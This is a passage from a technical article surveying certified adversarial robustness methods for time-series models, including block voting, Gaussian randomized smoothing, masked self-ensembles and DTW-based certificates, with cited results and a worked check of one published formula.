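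*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the idea to computer files, a form of one-dimensional data, with a classifier that examines one chunk at a time. An attacker's edits affected only some of the chunks, which made the detector unusually robust, though large enough insertions could still defeat it.

To use block voting on time series, a defender would have to normalise each block separately, because if normalisation uses the whole window, one altered step changes every block and the proof fails. Each prediction would also require 128 runs of the classifier, each on only 16 steps.

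### Gaussian smoothing and time series

The certificates that researchers have tested on time series mostly limit the overall size of the change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the standard method. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If that label wins at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

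R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.51. An attacker could change any one step by up to 0.51, any four by up to 0.26 each or all 128 by up to 0.045 each without changing the label. A single spike of height 5 is far outside this limit, but block voting can certify against a spike of any height. Block voting offers no protection against a tiny change to every step, which Gaussian smoothing can certify against.

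Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested Gaussian smoothing on six datasets. The table gives results for a convolutional network, InceptionTime, on a chemical sensor dataset and a set of hand movements:

| Noise, σ | Chlorine: accuracy | Chlorine: average radius | CricketX: accuracy | CricketX: average radius |
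|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 | 82.3% | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 83.1% | 0.814 |
| 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 | 78.5% | 2.078 |

On CricketX, more noise gave much larger certificates with little loss of accuracy, but on the chlorine data accuracy fell sharply. The largest radius on the chlorine data may mean only that the classifier gives nearly every series the same label, which would make it very robust but useless.

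To improve the certificates, Dong, Li and colleagues trained the network with a random 10% of time steps hidden, then averaged its outputs over five fixed masks. At σ = 0.4, this roughly doubled the average radius on the chlorine data, to between 0.53 and 0.54. PGD attacks of ℓ2 size 0.25 succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 55% with ordinary smoothing and about 25% with masks. At size 1.0, the attacks still succeeded at least 84% of the time. The masks didn't consistently help an LSTM-based network. They also hide too few steps to give a block-voting certificate, because most altered steps remain visible under most masks.

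*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) combines smoothing with filtering to protect classifiers of radio signals. For forecasters, a certificate has to limit how far the forecast can move, since there is no label to preserve. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) derived such a guarantee for single series, and Liu, Park and colleagues extended it to several. They prove that a perturbation δ can change the probability that the forecasts stay below any given levels by at most

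√d ‖δ‖₂ / σ,

where d is the number of series. With ten series, this limit exceeds 1 as soon as ‖δ‖₂ is larger than 0.32σ, and a limit above 1 rules nothing out. The theorem also assumes noise of a fixed size, whereas their experiments used noise proportional to each value.

Some researchers object to ℓ2 limits altogether, because moving a series slightly in time can produce a large ℓ2 distance without changing its meaning. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, instead measure distance by dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches each step to a nearby one before comparing values. They smooth an anomaly detector with Gaussian noise to obtain an ℓ2 radius r, then convert it into a DTW radius e:

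e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise.

For each step, they find the largest difference between its value and those nearby. M is the largest of these differences, and R here is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a series varies quickly, R is large and the certified radius is often zero.

The printed formula also appears to give too large a value of e. For a 128-step series that alternates between 0 and 0.1, with each value compared with its immediate neighbours and r = 1.5, it gives e ≈ 0.89. But an attacker can swap the two levels and widen the swing slightly, to about 0.133 and −0.033. The ℓ2 distance is then just over 1.5, outside the original guarantee, while the DTW distance is only about 0.41, well below 0.89. The safe conversion is e = r − R, which gives 0.37 in this example.

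The proof shows that every series within DTW distance e is also within ℓ2 distance r, so the new certificate covers no attack that the original ℓ2 certificate missed. In tests under DTW attacks, the defended detector's F1 score was up to 18.7% higher than that of an ordinary smoothed detector. The improvement may come from other changes, such as removing noise before scoring and using a percentile of the scores.

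Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limit changes to a series' statistical features rather than its individual values. They found that some perturbations moved a series further than the distance between two series from different classes, so an ℓ2 limit may permit changes that alter the correct label. But limits on summary statistics can restrict a short burst only weakly, because it may barely change the mean.
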